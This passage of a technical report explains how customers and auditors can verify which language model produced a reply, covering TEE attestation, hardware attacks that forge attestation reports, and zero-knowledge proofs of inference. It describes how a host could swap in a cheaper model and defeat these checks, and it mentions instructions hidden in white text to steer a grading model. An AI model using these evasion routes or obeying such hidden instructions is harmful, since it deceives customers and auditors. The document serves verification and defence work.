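One report can support many receipts, so the chip doesn't have to attest to every reply. If the report didn't contain *K*, a host could present a report from a genuine TEE while answering its customers from an ordinary server. The program must also sign only text that its own model has just generated. Otherwise, the host could have it sign a cheaper model's replies.

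### The verifier's checks

A customer's software, or an auditor acting for the customer, can go through the evidence in this order:

1. Certificate chain. The signatures on the CPU's and the GPU's reports must lead back to the makers' root keys.
2. Revocation. Neither chip's key may be on its maker's list of cancelled keys.
3. Firmware level. The versions in the reports must include the fixes for known attacks, and debug mode must be off, since it lets the operator look inside.
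4. Published build. The measurement must match software whose source code is public, and anyone who follows the build instructions must get the same image, bit for bit. Otherwise the customer knows the hash of a program but not what the program does. A public log of approved builds stops the provider from giving one customer a special version.
5. Freshness. The report must contain the customer's nonce, or the host could replay one from before it changed the software.
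6. Binding to the reply. The key in the report must verify the receipt, and the receipt's hashes must match the request, the reply and the manifest.

A court that examines the evidence two years later can't send a nonce. It would need a trusted timestamp, the certificates and the revocation lists from the time of the reply, so the customer has to save all of these. The first check may also be weaker for Intel's chips than for AMD's, because Intel signs its reports with P-256, the elliptic curve that Soghoian's source described as broken, while AMD uses the larger P-384.

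Many services apply the sixth check to the connection instead of to each reply. They tie the attestation to the encrypted connection, then trust whatever arrives over it. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of doing this. None of them stopped an attacker from showing the customer a good server's attestation while sending the customer's data to another machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp. Signing each reply would limit the harm to the evidence of which model replied, because the other machine doesn't have the signing key, but it wouldn't keep the prompt private.

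### Overhead on large models

The signatures take almost no time. The slowdown comes from encrypting data as it moves between the CPU and the GPU, or between GPUs.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured this on one NVIDIA Hopper GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used a server with eight B200s, which are newer Blackwell GPUs. Each study compared runs of the same model with protection on and off. In the table, the load is the number of requests in progress at once, and the loss is the fall in throughput relative to an unprotected server.

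| Model | Hardware | Load | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 100 | 14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 40–50 | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 B200 | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, patched software | 1 B200 | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), patched | 4 B200s | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, patched | 8 B200s | 32 | About 3% |

The range on a single B200 depends more on software than on the chip. Outside confidential mode, a server copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU computes the next one. In confidential mode, the standard version of SGLang waits for the copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid's patch moves the copying to a separate worker. Each instruction from the CPU to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. When they ran Qwen3.5-9B on vLLM with eight requests at a time, each step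 needed about 185 instructions, which added 2.3 milliseconds to the usual 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of that delay.

Software can't eliminate all of the loss when a model runs on several GPUs, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. Most of that data is sent while the model processes the prompt, so the loss is larger for short replies. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, with prompts of 1,024 tokens, the loss was 14.4% for replies of 256 tokens. The 3% in the table is for replies of 2,048 tokens.

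Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% from another H100 test, in which requests arrived at a fixed rate, but they divide by the slower figure. Dividing by the normal speed gives losses of 15.0% and 17.5%. In that test, Mistral-7B took 280 seconds on average to produce its first token even without protection, so requests were arriving far faster than the server could handle them. The reported increases of 22% and 28% in waiting time therefore come mostly from a growing queue. Nobody in either study tried the patches on an H100, where they might help too.

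Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which publishes attestation software. They didn't measure how long start-up and attestation take, and their results cover only a single server. Confidential mode blocks the fast route that GPUs in different servers use to exchange data, so a provider that spreads a model over many servers can't assume the 3% figure applies.

### Confidential AI services

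Several large companies already run AI models in attested environments, mostly to protect privacy. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes images of the server software for outsiders to inspect, and the phone sends data only to servers that attest to running a published version. Google announced a similar system for its Gemini models, Private AI Compute, in November 2025, and Meta has one for WhatsApp called Private Processing.

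Users of these services want to know that nobody can read their messages. They have no contract for a particular model version, and the company could switch to a smaller model in the next software release without breaking its privacy promise. Apple and Google also design the chips, own the servers and train the models. A customer who suspected either company of substituting a model would be relying on attestation signed with that company's own root key.

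Microsoft's confidential inferencing service on Azure goes further towards proving the model's identity. According to Bicakci, its public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt. Attestation therefore shows the customer that the model is on the approved list, but it identifies the model only as precisely as the list does.

Tinfoil, a start-up that serves open-weight models on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, comes closest to the full chain. It publishes its server code and includes a root hash of the weights in the configuration that its TEEs attest to. Since anyone can download the weights, customers can compute the hash themselves. The developers of the leading closed models don't offer customers anything comparable.

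### Attested audits and grant decisions

Schnabl and colleagues wanted to prove that the model people use is the one that passed a safety test, even if the developer won't show the auditor the weights and the auditor won't show the developer the test. Each side encrypts its material and sends it to a TEE, which runs the test and records the score in a public log, along with hashes of the model, the test code and the data. A TEE serving the public then loads the model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with an attestation covering the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

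For compressed models, an optional first step is for a TEE to quantise the original weights and attest to the hashes of both versions. This proves that the smaller model came from the larger one by a known procedure. A provider that openly sells a compressed version could use this to prove which model it was compressed from.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, quantised to 4 bits, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which don't support GPUs. It answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks at 1.84 tokens a second, so a 400-token answer would take more than three and a half minutes. An ordinary GPU running the 16-bit model produced 202 tokens a second. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's 12 cents. (The paper's own figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an unprotected CPU.) Most of the gap between the enclave and the GPU comes from using a CPU, since the same number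 of processor cores without an enclave produced only 2.04 tokens a second. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to perhaps fivefold, and the Blackwell results suggest that it could now be far lower.

Bicakci's design for grant applications uses the same kind of evidence for an individual decision. The agency keeps its model and scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their applications to them. When it adopts a model, it signs a manifest containing hashes of the model, the rubric, the prompt template and the software, and publishes it in a public log. For each application, the TEE signs a bundle containing the score, its justification, the two file hashes described earlier and a hash of the complete model input. An appeal board can then confirm, without seeing the model or the rubric, that the agency used the same ones for this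 applicant as for everyone else.

The cleaning step looks for instructions to the model that an applicant may have hidden in the file, for example in white text on a white page, and records what it finds. It runs outside the TEE, so the board has to repeat it on the original file to be sure the agency didn't remove anything else.

Bicakci hasn't built the system, and the description has gaps that a builder would need to fill. The design relies on the attestation report to certify the TEE's signing key, but the formula for the report omits the key. The checks listed for outside verifiers don't include revocation or firmware level. Bicakci points out that the agency would have a conflict of interest if it maintained its own manifest, and would prefer an independent body to do it.

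### Attacks on the hardware

Attestation depends on the chip being secure. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that let a person with physical access to a server defeat its trusted execution environment with a small device attached to the memory. The devices for two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). More attacks followed in 2026, some of which need only software.

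| Attack | Made public | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Physical | Broke the server version of SGX, an older Intel TEE |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Physical | Extracted secrets from Intel and AMD TEEs with older memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical | Extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines |
| StackWarp | January 2026 | Control of the host's software | Ran an attacker's code inside AMD's protected virtual machines |
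| DDRop | September 2026 | Brief physical access, plus control of the host's software | Forged the measurement in Intel's reports |
| Mior | November 2026 | Control of the hypervisor and the BIOS | Forged AMD's reports |

Attacks that forge attestation reports are the most damaging to proof of which model ran. A host can use a key extracted by TEE.fail to sign a report for a TEE that doesn't exist. SecurityWeek notes that the attack also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation, because that relies on the CPU's TEE. The TEE.fail researchers ran GPU programs with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's check.

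In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started their own backdoored virtual machine and, without a stolen key, made a genuine, up-to-date Intel processor sign a report containing a legitimate program's measurement. The attack uses a device whose parts cost $159. Installing it takes minutes, and the attacker can then do everything from software. Intel's stronger memory protection mode blocks some other DDRop attacks, but not this forgery.

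The Mior attack doesn't require physical access to the machine. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), a malicious hypervisor can use it to read and change protected memory or to forge valid attestation reports. The attacker also needs control of the BIOS, the software that starts the machine, which is hard for an outsider to get but which the server's owner already has.

Chip makers' responses have depended on whether they consider an attack in scope, and their threat models exclude physical attacks. SC Media reported that Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but that neither plans to issue a fix. In *TDXRay*, its reply to researchers who had tracked the memory use of protected programs, AMD also called that tracking known, documented and out of scope.

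Mior was different because a TEE is supposed to withstand a malicious hypervisor. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* says that AMD's firmware fix is dated 12 August and that AMD planned to send server makers the full platform update in December. A verifier has good reason to reject reports from a server without that update, and would use the firmware check to find out whether the server has it.

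### When the suspect owns the machine

The makers' position makes sense for a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider and worries about hackers or a rogue administrator. Physical access is hard to get in a guarded data centre, though KU Leuven suggests that maintenance staff or government surveillance could provide it. In a dispute about which model answered, however, the suspect may be the host itself. It owns the servers, can work on them for as long as it likes and employs the people who guard them. It also saves money on every request it sends to a cheaper model, so a $159 device would soon pay for itself.

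A host may need to extract the key from only one processor to sign reports for a whole warehouse of ordinary servers. All the reports would appear to come from the same chip, however, so someone who collected and compared reports from many customers could detect the cheating if that chip seemed to answer more requests than one server can handle.

Attestation makes it harder to substitute a model secretly, even for a host that owns the hardware. Without attestation, the host can make the switch by editing a configuration file and later blame a mistake. Tampering with hardware and forging a report requires specialist staff, who might disclose it, and would be very hard to pass off as an accident.

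A lasting repair would require new hardware. Sakurai traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to how the processors encrypt memory, which a firmware update can't change. An earlier Intel TEE for personal computers resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. Most proposed remedies therefore involve proving that the machine is somewhere nobody could have attached anything to it.

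Several schemes use the identity number in every processor. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let a machine's owner sign a certificate for that number, and the customer checks that the number in the certificate matches the one in the attestation. AMD offers cloud companies a special signing key that ties a report to the company. Each of these works only with its maker's chips. Sakurai's TEE Anchor is similar to Intel's scheme but works with several makers' chips. Checking its certificate took about 5 milliseconds in tests. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead links the TEE to a separate security chip that the cloud company has certified. Sakurai objects that this adds the second chip's weaknesses and that a report from that chip takes 300 to 550 milliseconds.

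The usefulness of such a certificate depends on who signs it. If a start-up serves a model on servers rented from a large cloud company, the cloud company can certify that the machines are in its data centre, where the start-up can't physically access them. This certificate is useful because the cloud company gains nothing if the start-up substitutes a different model. If the cloud company serves the model itself, its certificate proves only that the company being checked has the machine. Sakurai's threat model explicitly excludes this case by assuming that the attacker can't access the certifying organisation's own servers.

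The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, comes nearer to dealing with an owner who cheats. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations. A majority must approve each entry, and members may have to inspect a machine in person or fit it with a tamper-evident tag. This is slow and expensive. The protection also has to last after the visit, because a technician needs only a few minutes to install a device like DDRop's, so customers would be relying on the tags and on whoever inspects them.

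Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same job on TEEs from different makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. A customer who required attestations from two makers would force a cheating host to break two designs instead of one. That might be reasonable for a safety audit done once per release, but it would double the computing bill for everyday replies.

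## How a zero-knowledge proof of inference is built

Unlike attestation, which depends on a chip owned by a host that may be the suspect, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on hardware. The provider (the prover) supplies a file of numbers, which the customer or an auditor (the verifier) checks with ordinary software and without the weights. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation, because a few random checks can expose a wrong answer with much less work than computing the right one.

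### A random check of a matrix product

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each inner bracket is a row:

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The verifier picks two random numbers, *r* = (1, 2). In each row of B it multiplies the first entry by 1 and the second by 2 and adds the results. It then does the same to A with the two numbers this gives, and to C with *r*:

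B*r* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)

A(B*r*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)

C*r* = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

If the provider had changed the 50 to 51, C*r* would be (63, 145), and the two sides wouldn't match. The check saves no work on matrices this small, but for matrices 4,096 numbers wide, it takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

The provider must not know *r* in advance. If it did, it could change the second row of C to (45, 49) and still pass, because 45 + 98 is also 143. If the verifier picks each number in *r* from a billion possibilities after the provider has fixed C, a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

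The verifier still needs every entry of A and B, and one of them holds the secret weights. A second random pair, *s* = (2, 1), reduces the claim further by mixing the rows. Mixing the rows of A gives (5, 8), and mixing the two entries of C*r* gives 2 × 63 + 143 = 269. If the product is right, then

5 × 17 + 8 × 23 = 269

which it is. The claim about a whole matrix has become a claim about one sum of products. In a real model that sum has thousands of terms, and a protocol called sumcheck lets the verifier check it without seeing them.

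### A sumcheck by hand

Take four weights, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four inputs, 1, 4, 2 and 5. The prover claims that

1×1 + 2×4 + 3×2 + 4×5 = 35

Label the four positions with two bits, *x* and *y*: (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The formula 1 + 2*x* + *y* gives the four weights at those positions, and 1 + *x* + 3*y* gives the inputs. Multiplying the formulas gives

*g*(*x*, *y*) = (1 + 2*x* + *y*)(1 + *x* + 3*y*)

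so the claim is that the four values of *g* add up to 35. The formulas also have values at other positions, such as *x* = 3 and *y* = 2, and the verifier uses these to catch a cheat.

| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Verifier picks | New claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *g*(*x*,0) + *g*(*x*,1) = 9 + 13*x* + 4*x*² | At 0 and 1: 9 + 26 = 35 | *x* = 3 | 84 |
| 2 | *g*(3,*y*) = 28 + 25*y* + 3*y*² | At 0 and 1: 28 + 56 = 84 | *y* = 2 | 90 |

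At the end, the verifier needs just two numbers: the weight formula at (3, 2), which is 9, and the input formula there, which is 10. Their product is 90, as claimed.

Suppose the prover claims 36 instead. It has to send a false formula in the first round, such as 9 + 14*x* + 4*x*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 36. At *x* = 3 this gives 87 instead of 84, so the prover must now defend another false claim. It can send 28 + 28*y* + 3*y*², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 87, but at *y* = 2 this gives 96, and the true product is 90. The prover avoids detection only if the verifier picks a number where the false and true formulas agree, and two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two numbers.

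Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The probability that the verifier accepts a false claim is at most the number of rounds times the highest power in the formulas, divided by the number of values the verifier can pick from. In Sable, Solberg's proof system, this limit is 24 divided by about 2¹²⁴. Proving a large matrix product this way takes the prover fewer steps than computing it. Almost all of Sable's proving time goes to the other parts of the proof.

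### Rewriting the model in whole numbers

These checks need exact arithmetic, which rules out floating-point numbers, so the builder first converts the model to use integers. According to *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025), the usual method is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each value as a whole number and a scale. For example, 0.75 becomes 96 with a scale of 1/128.

Solberg defines every step exactly, so that each combination of prompt and seed has only one correct output. Weights are whole numbers from −127 to 127, halves round up, and if two tokens tie for the highest score, the one with the lower number is chosen. The proof does all its arithmetic modulo a prime number *p*, so a result that reaches *p* starts again from zero.

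The rewriting reduces accuracy somewhat. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit original. Two ordinary 8-bit versions lost at most 0.2 points. On the school mathematics test GSM8K, the integer version scored 88.0% and the original 88.6%.

The provider also has to serve the integer model to customers, because a reply from the ordinary floating-point version would usually fail the proof. Song objects to this requirement and instead checks random parts of the floating-point run. Customers then get the same model as before, but the proof has to allow for some error.

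### Committing before the questions

The prover runs the integer model over the prompt and the finished reply and records the intermediate values. For 16,384 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg's record contains about 600 billion numbers. The prover commits to them before it learns any of the verifier's questions. The developer has already published a commitment to the weights with the model.

The prover has to commit to these numbers and also show that the weight formula equals 9 at (3, 2) without revealing the weights. An ordinary hash can do only the first, but a polynomial commitment can do both. Sable builds one from the redundant encoding and Merkle tree described earlier. In the earlier example, the weights 5 and 3 were encoded as 8, 11, 14 and 17. The weights 6 and 2 would give 8, 10, 12 and 14, which differs in three of the four places, because two different straight lines cross at most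 once. In Sable's encoding, any two different lists of weights differ in at least half of the places, so the verifier is likely to detect even a tiny change to the weights by opening a few places at random.

Some systems use elliptic curves for this step, including ZKTorch and the one in *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026). Anyone who could break the curve could forge proofs, so after the December 2026 announcements a buyer should ask which kind of commitment a system uses. ZKTorch's commitments also need a one-time setup in which a group of people create a secret and then destroy their shares of it. If all of them kept their shares, they could forge proofs too.

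### Lookups for rounding and softmax

Sumcheck handles sums and products, but a model also rounds its results, normalises rows of numbers to a standard size, and applies softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into shares that add up to one. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses one method for the matrix products and another for these other steps.

To prove a rounding step, the prover supplies the answer, and the verifier checks the remainder. Suppose the model divides 1,234 by 16 and rounds to 77. Then

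1,234 + 8 − 16 × 77 = 10

where the 8 makes halves round up. The answer is correct exactly when the remainder is between 0 and 15. The wrong answers 76 and 78 would leave 26 and −6. The prover therefore has to show that 10 appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to 15. For softmax, the table lists each possible input next to its rounded exponential, and the prover shows that its pair of numbers is one of the rows.

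Sable keeps all of its fixed tables in one list of 67 million rows. Wang's tables have 65,536 entries each, and using them had no measurable effect on how well the models predicted text.

A proof can need hundreds of billions of lookups, so the prover checks them in bulk with a method called LogUp. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 1, 3 and 3. It commits to a count for each entry, here one 1 and two 3s. The verifier then picks a random number Z, say 5, and compares two sums:

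Lookups: 1/(5−1) + 1/(5−3) + 1/(5−3) = 1.25

Table: 1/(5−1) + 2/(5−3) = 1.25

If the prover had replaced one 3 with a 4, which isn't in the table, the lookups would add up to 1.75. A prover that knew Z in advance could still pass by claiming one 1 and three 3s, which also add up to 1.75. But those counts would fail if the verifier picked 6 for Z, because the lookups would then add up to about 1.03 and the fake counts to 1.2. The prover must therefore commit to its counts before the verifier picks Z.

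### Linking the layers

A valid proof for each layer isn't enough, because a provider could combine the first half of one run with the second half of another.

Sable starts from the output and works backwards. Checking the last layer leaves a claim still to be verified about that layer's input, which is the previous layer's output. Checking the previous layer leaves a claim about its input, and so on until the claim is about the prompt, which the verifier already has.

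Wang proves each layer separately, so several machines can work on the proof at once. The prover publishes a commitment to the values at every boundary between layers. Each layer's output commitment must match the next layer's input commitment, and all the layers must use weights from the same published root. The layers' error probabilities add up, but Wang puts the total for 32 layers at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷. An auditor who checks only some of the layers does not get that guarantee.

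### Replacing the verifier with a hash

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be online to ask questions. A recording of the exchange would not convince anyone else, because the prover and verifier could have agreed on the questions beforehand.

The Fiat-Shamir transform solves both problems by having the prover derive each question from a hash of everything it has sent so far. In the small sumcheck, the prover would hash the claim, 35, together with the formula 9 + 13*x* + 4*x*², and the result would determine *x*. Changing the formula would change *x*, so the prover couldn't tailor the formula to a known *x*. Anyone, including a court, can recompute the hashes later.

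Each hash has to cover everything the question is supposed to test. If Sable computed Z before hashing the lookup counts, a prover could use the fake counts from the example above. A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens contains about 506,000 of these questions.

The transform also gives a cheating prover more chances. A live verifier would catch its first failed attempt, but a prover working alone can alter its proof and try again until the hashes produce questions it can answer. The probability that any single attempt succeeds therefore has to be extremely small.

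### Hiding the weights

The proof so far leaks information. In the sumcheck, the verifier learned that the weight formula equals 9 at (3, 2). Enough such values would reveal the weights, as would enough of the opened positions.

To hide the values in its sumcheck messages, the prover first commits to a mask, which is a formula with random coefficients. It then runs the sumcheck on the real formula plus a random multiple of the mask, so the three coefficients of a message such as 9 + 13*x* + 4*x*² are replaced by numbers that look random. The prover learns the multiple only after committing to the mask, so it can't choose a mask that cancels an error. The weights also need a hiding commitment.

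Cryptographers define "reveals nothing" using a simulator, a program that can produce proofs that look just like real ones without having the weights. If such a simulator exists, the proofs can't contain useful information about the weights. The simulator must have some advantage that real provers lack, because otherwise provers could use the same method to forge proofs. In ZKTorch, that advantage is access to the secret from the setup.

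Masking may add little work for the prover. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs of Sable's general type with about 3% more prover work. Dalal had Claude formalise VEIL's main theorems in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Sable doesn't have masks yet, so it isn't strictly a zero-knowledge system. Solberg says that each piece is standard, but that combining them with Sable's layer-by-layer prover needs its own analysis.

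Masks hide the weights and intermediate values from the verifier, but the provider still sees the prompt, which it needs to run the model.

### The statement

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Solberg's statement has five parts:

(C, policy, *x*, *y*, *n*)

C is the commitment to the weights, *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, and *n* is a random number from the customer. The policy contains the temperature, the maximum length and the list of tokens that end a reply. The seed is a hash of everything except the reply:

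seed = SHA-256("seed" ‖ *n* ‖ C ‖ SHA-256(*x*) ‖ policy)

The statement is true if there are weights W that meet three conditions:

1. C is a commitment to W.
2. Each token of *y* is the one the integer model picks when it runs with W and the seed on the prompt and the earlier tokens.
3. The reply ends where the policy says it should. No token before the last is a stop token, and the last is either a stop token or at the maximum length.

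Suppose the full reply is "Safe for adults. Never give it to children." Without the third condition, the first sentence alone would have a valid proof. The verifier also has to check the policy, because otherwise the provider could set the maximum length to four tokens and cut the reply off after the first sentence.

The seed matters when the model picks tokens at random. Suppose the model gives "yes" 5 of 10 positions (0 to 4), "no" 3 (5 to 7) and "perhaps" 2 (8 and 9). If the seed gives position 6, the only valid token is "no". Without a seed in the statement being proved, all three tokens would be valid. At a temperature of 1, Sable can pick any token at least about 1/8,000 as likely as the most likely one, so without a seed a huge number of replies would have valid proofs.

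The hollow LLM attack shows that the first condition identifies the model only if someone trustworthy has linked C to a name. Other systems may also prove less. According to Solberg, a proof from Anthropic's FlashProve covers a single token by default.

### The probability that a false proof passes

Sable's soundness error is 2⁻¹⁰³·⁴, or about 1 in 10³¹, for each hash a cheating prover computes. A prover that computed a trillion hashes a second for 37 years would have roughly a 1 in 11 billion chance of getting a false statement accepted.

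The largest part of that error comes from the commitment. The verifier opens 153 random places in the encoding, and in Solberg's analysis each one misses a bad encoding with probability at most about 72%. The probability that all 153 miss it is at most 0.717¹⁵³, or about 2⁻⁷³. The prover must also solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before it learns which places to open, so each attempt to get a set that misses the bad encoding takes that much work, which accounts for the remaining factor of 2⁻³⁰.

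For a provider that computes up to 2⁶⁴ hashes, Song's error is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, nearly the same as Sable's at about 2⁻³⁹. But Song's statement is looser because it allows some faulty computation. In another mode, which uses a seed from outside the provider, Song's error is at most 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

These figures assume that the design and the software are correct, and a mistake in either is far more likely than a one in 10³¹ accident. Song used Lean to check the protocol's soundness and an executable verifier. FlashProve's protocol also has a Lean proof, although Solberg notes that its developers tested the programs that run it but did not prove them correct. Solberg's own proofs are on paper, and one step combines published theorems in a way that no single theorem covers. Solberg also tested the software by corrupting each message of a proof in turn and confirming that the verifier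 rejected each version.

### When arithmetic wraps around

The clock arithmetic can cause one kind of mistake. Sable's prime, 2,130,706,433, is small enough for a processor to handle quickly, but a model's intermediate results can exceed it, and two different numbers can then look the same to the verifier.

Solberg gives an example from normalisation. The model adds up the squares of a row of numbers, then multiplies or divides the total by a power of two to bring it between 16,384 and 65,535, where a table lists inverse square roots. If the total is 130,050, the honest step is to divide by 4, which gives 32,512 and a remainder of 2. A cheating prover could multiply by 16,384 instead:

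130,050 × 16,384 = 2,130,739,200 = *p* + 32,767

Modulo *p*, the result is 32,767, which is also in the right range, so it would pass the table check. But the prover would then have the wrong power of two, the model would scale the row about 256 times too high, and the verifier would accept a run that didn't follow the model's rules.

Sable prevents this with an extra lookup that lets the model multiply the total only if it is below 65,536. When Solberg removed that lookup from the prover and the verifier, the forged proof passed.

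Bulk lookups have a similar weakness. If a prover looks up the same invalid value exactly *p* times, the fractions for that value add up to *p*/(Z − value), which is zero modulo *p*, so the value disappears from the sum. This is possible in practice because a 16,384-token proof makes more than 300 times *p* lookups. Sable splits the lookups into groups of about a billion, which is less than *p*, and keeps separate counts for each group.

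A larger prime would avoid most of these traps. zkLLM uses one so large that any intermediate value fits, but each calculation is slower.

### A correct run, not a historical event

A valid proof shows that a correct run exists in which these weights, with this prompt and seed, lead to this reply. It doesn't show that the run happened on a particular machine at a particular time, or that the customer received its output. The prover works from a finished reply, so it can make the proof a week later on a rented computer.

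A host could answer a customer with a cheap model, then later run the advertised model on the same prompt and prove that reply instead. The proof would be valid, but it would cover a reply the customer never saw. A signed receipt issued with the original reply would expose the switch, because its hash wouldn't match the text in the proof. If both models happened to give the same reply, neither the proof nor the receipt would reveal that the cheap model had run, but the customer would still have received the same text the advertised model produces.

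A zero-knowledge proof of inference may satisfy the customer, but not someone who needs to know where or when the computation took place. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development. But an inspector who wanted to know what a data centre was doing on a certain night would need other evidence, such as attestation or a visit.

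The customer's random number can provide an earliest possible date for the proof if the model samples its tokens at random, since nobody could have known the seed before the customer chose it. At temperature zero, the number doesn't affect the reply, so a server can reuse an old proof for a repeated prompt, as Solberg points out. The latest possible date has to come from a trusted timestamp or a log.

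The proof also doesn't show where the input came from. If the provider adds a web search result to the conversation, that text becomes part of the input, and the proof would be just as valid if the provider had made the text up. Solberg therefore counts such text as part of the prompt only if the customer can check its source.

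## What zero-knowledge proofs cost and cover in 2026

The first proofs of this kind covered small neural networks, such as image classifiers. In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of a language model with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. A year later, zkGPT proved a run of GPT-2, which is about a hundred times smaller, in about 22 seconds without a GPU. Solberg, who gives both figures, calculates that zkLLM takes 40 to 64 times as long as Sable per parameter and token, though newer chips probably account for part of the difference. In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, which can prove a model with 400 billion parameters.

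The table compares four systems from the autumn of 2026. FlashProve and Sable prove every layer of a run, while *Seal, Then Sample* and Song's FlashProve-Next prove only randomly chosen parts.

| | FlashProve | Sable | *Seal, Then Sample* | FlashProve-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-2-70B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 | CPU server with 2 TB of memory | One RTX 6000D |
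| Proving speed | About 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second | 1,259 seconds per proof | 450 seconds per proof |
| Overhead | 72–94 times | 41–50 times | – | – |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 134.8 MiB | 4.34 MiB | 8 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 seconds | 19 seconds | 46.3 seconds | – |
| Weights hidden | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| What the proof checks | One token by default | Every token and the ending | 5 of the run's 163 parts | 153 random samples |

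The two overhead figures have different baselines, so they don't show that Sable has lower overhead. FlashProve compares the GPU time for proving with that of vLLM running an 8-bit version of the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much across runs and 94 times as much at the heaviest load, presumably because a busy server gets more work out of each GPU. According to Song, the baseline is the time vLLM takes to read a prompt, which is much less per token than it takes to write a reply. If writing takes three to five times as long per token, as DiFR estimated, proving a reply would take roughly 14 to 31 times as much GPU time as writing it. Solberg compares Sable with a serving engine built for its integer model. That engine may be slower than vLLM, which would make Sable's overhead look smaller.

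### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's open model Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick is a mixture of experts, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many alternative blocks of weights, so each token uses about 17 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters.

The prover's work depends on the 17 billion, which helps explain how it can handle such a large model. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives two other reasons for its speed and modest hardware needs. The prover processes finished requests in batches, much as a server processes a prompt, and it copies the weights from ordinary memory to the GPU a few at a time. One 80-gigabyte H100 is therefore enough, if the machine also has about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

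Batching greatly reduces the GPU time needed to prove each request. A single request of 1,024 tokens takes 58.8 seconds to prove, or about 17 tokens a second. A batch of 24 takes 221 to 226 seconds, or about 9 seconds of GPU time per request. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, that is about 0.8 cents per request, but the customer has to wait nearly four minutes for the proof. Batches of 64 are slightly faster, at 123 tokens a second, but unreliable on a GPU of this size.

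The customer downloads a 6.5 MB commitment once, then an 18.78 MB proof for each request. Pogorelec reports that checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 CPU threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer is enough. Storage is a bigger burden for the provider, because the proofs for a million requests a day would take up almost 19 terabytes, compared with half a gigabyte for basic signed receipts.

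Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the provider has to commit again to keep the weights hidden. Proving that many requests would take a single GPU almost five years but a fleet of 1,000 under two days, so a large service would have to commit again several times a week.

#### One token per proof

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token. It shows that the model ranks that token highest after a specific window of text, and it takes that text as given.

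Suppose a cheap model writes a 200-token reply and the provider proves only the last token. The proof shows that Maverick would have produced that token after the other 199, but not which model wrote those 199. If the last token is a full stop or an end marker, the cheap model would probably have produced the same token as Maverick. Proving a 300-token reply one token at a time would require 300 proofs. At the speed and proof size Anthropic measured, they would take about 46 minutes of GPU time and 5.6 gigabytes.

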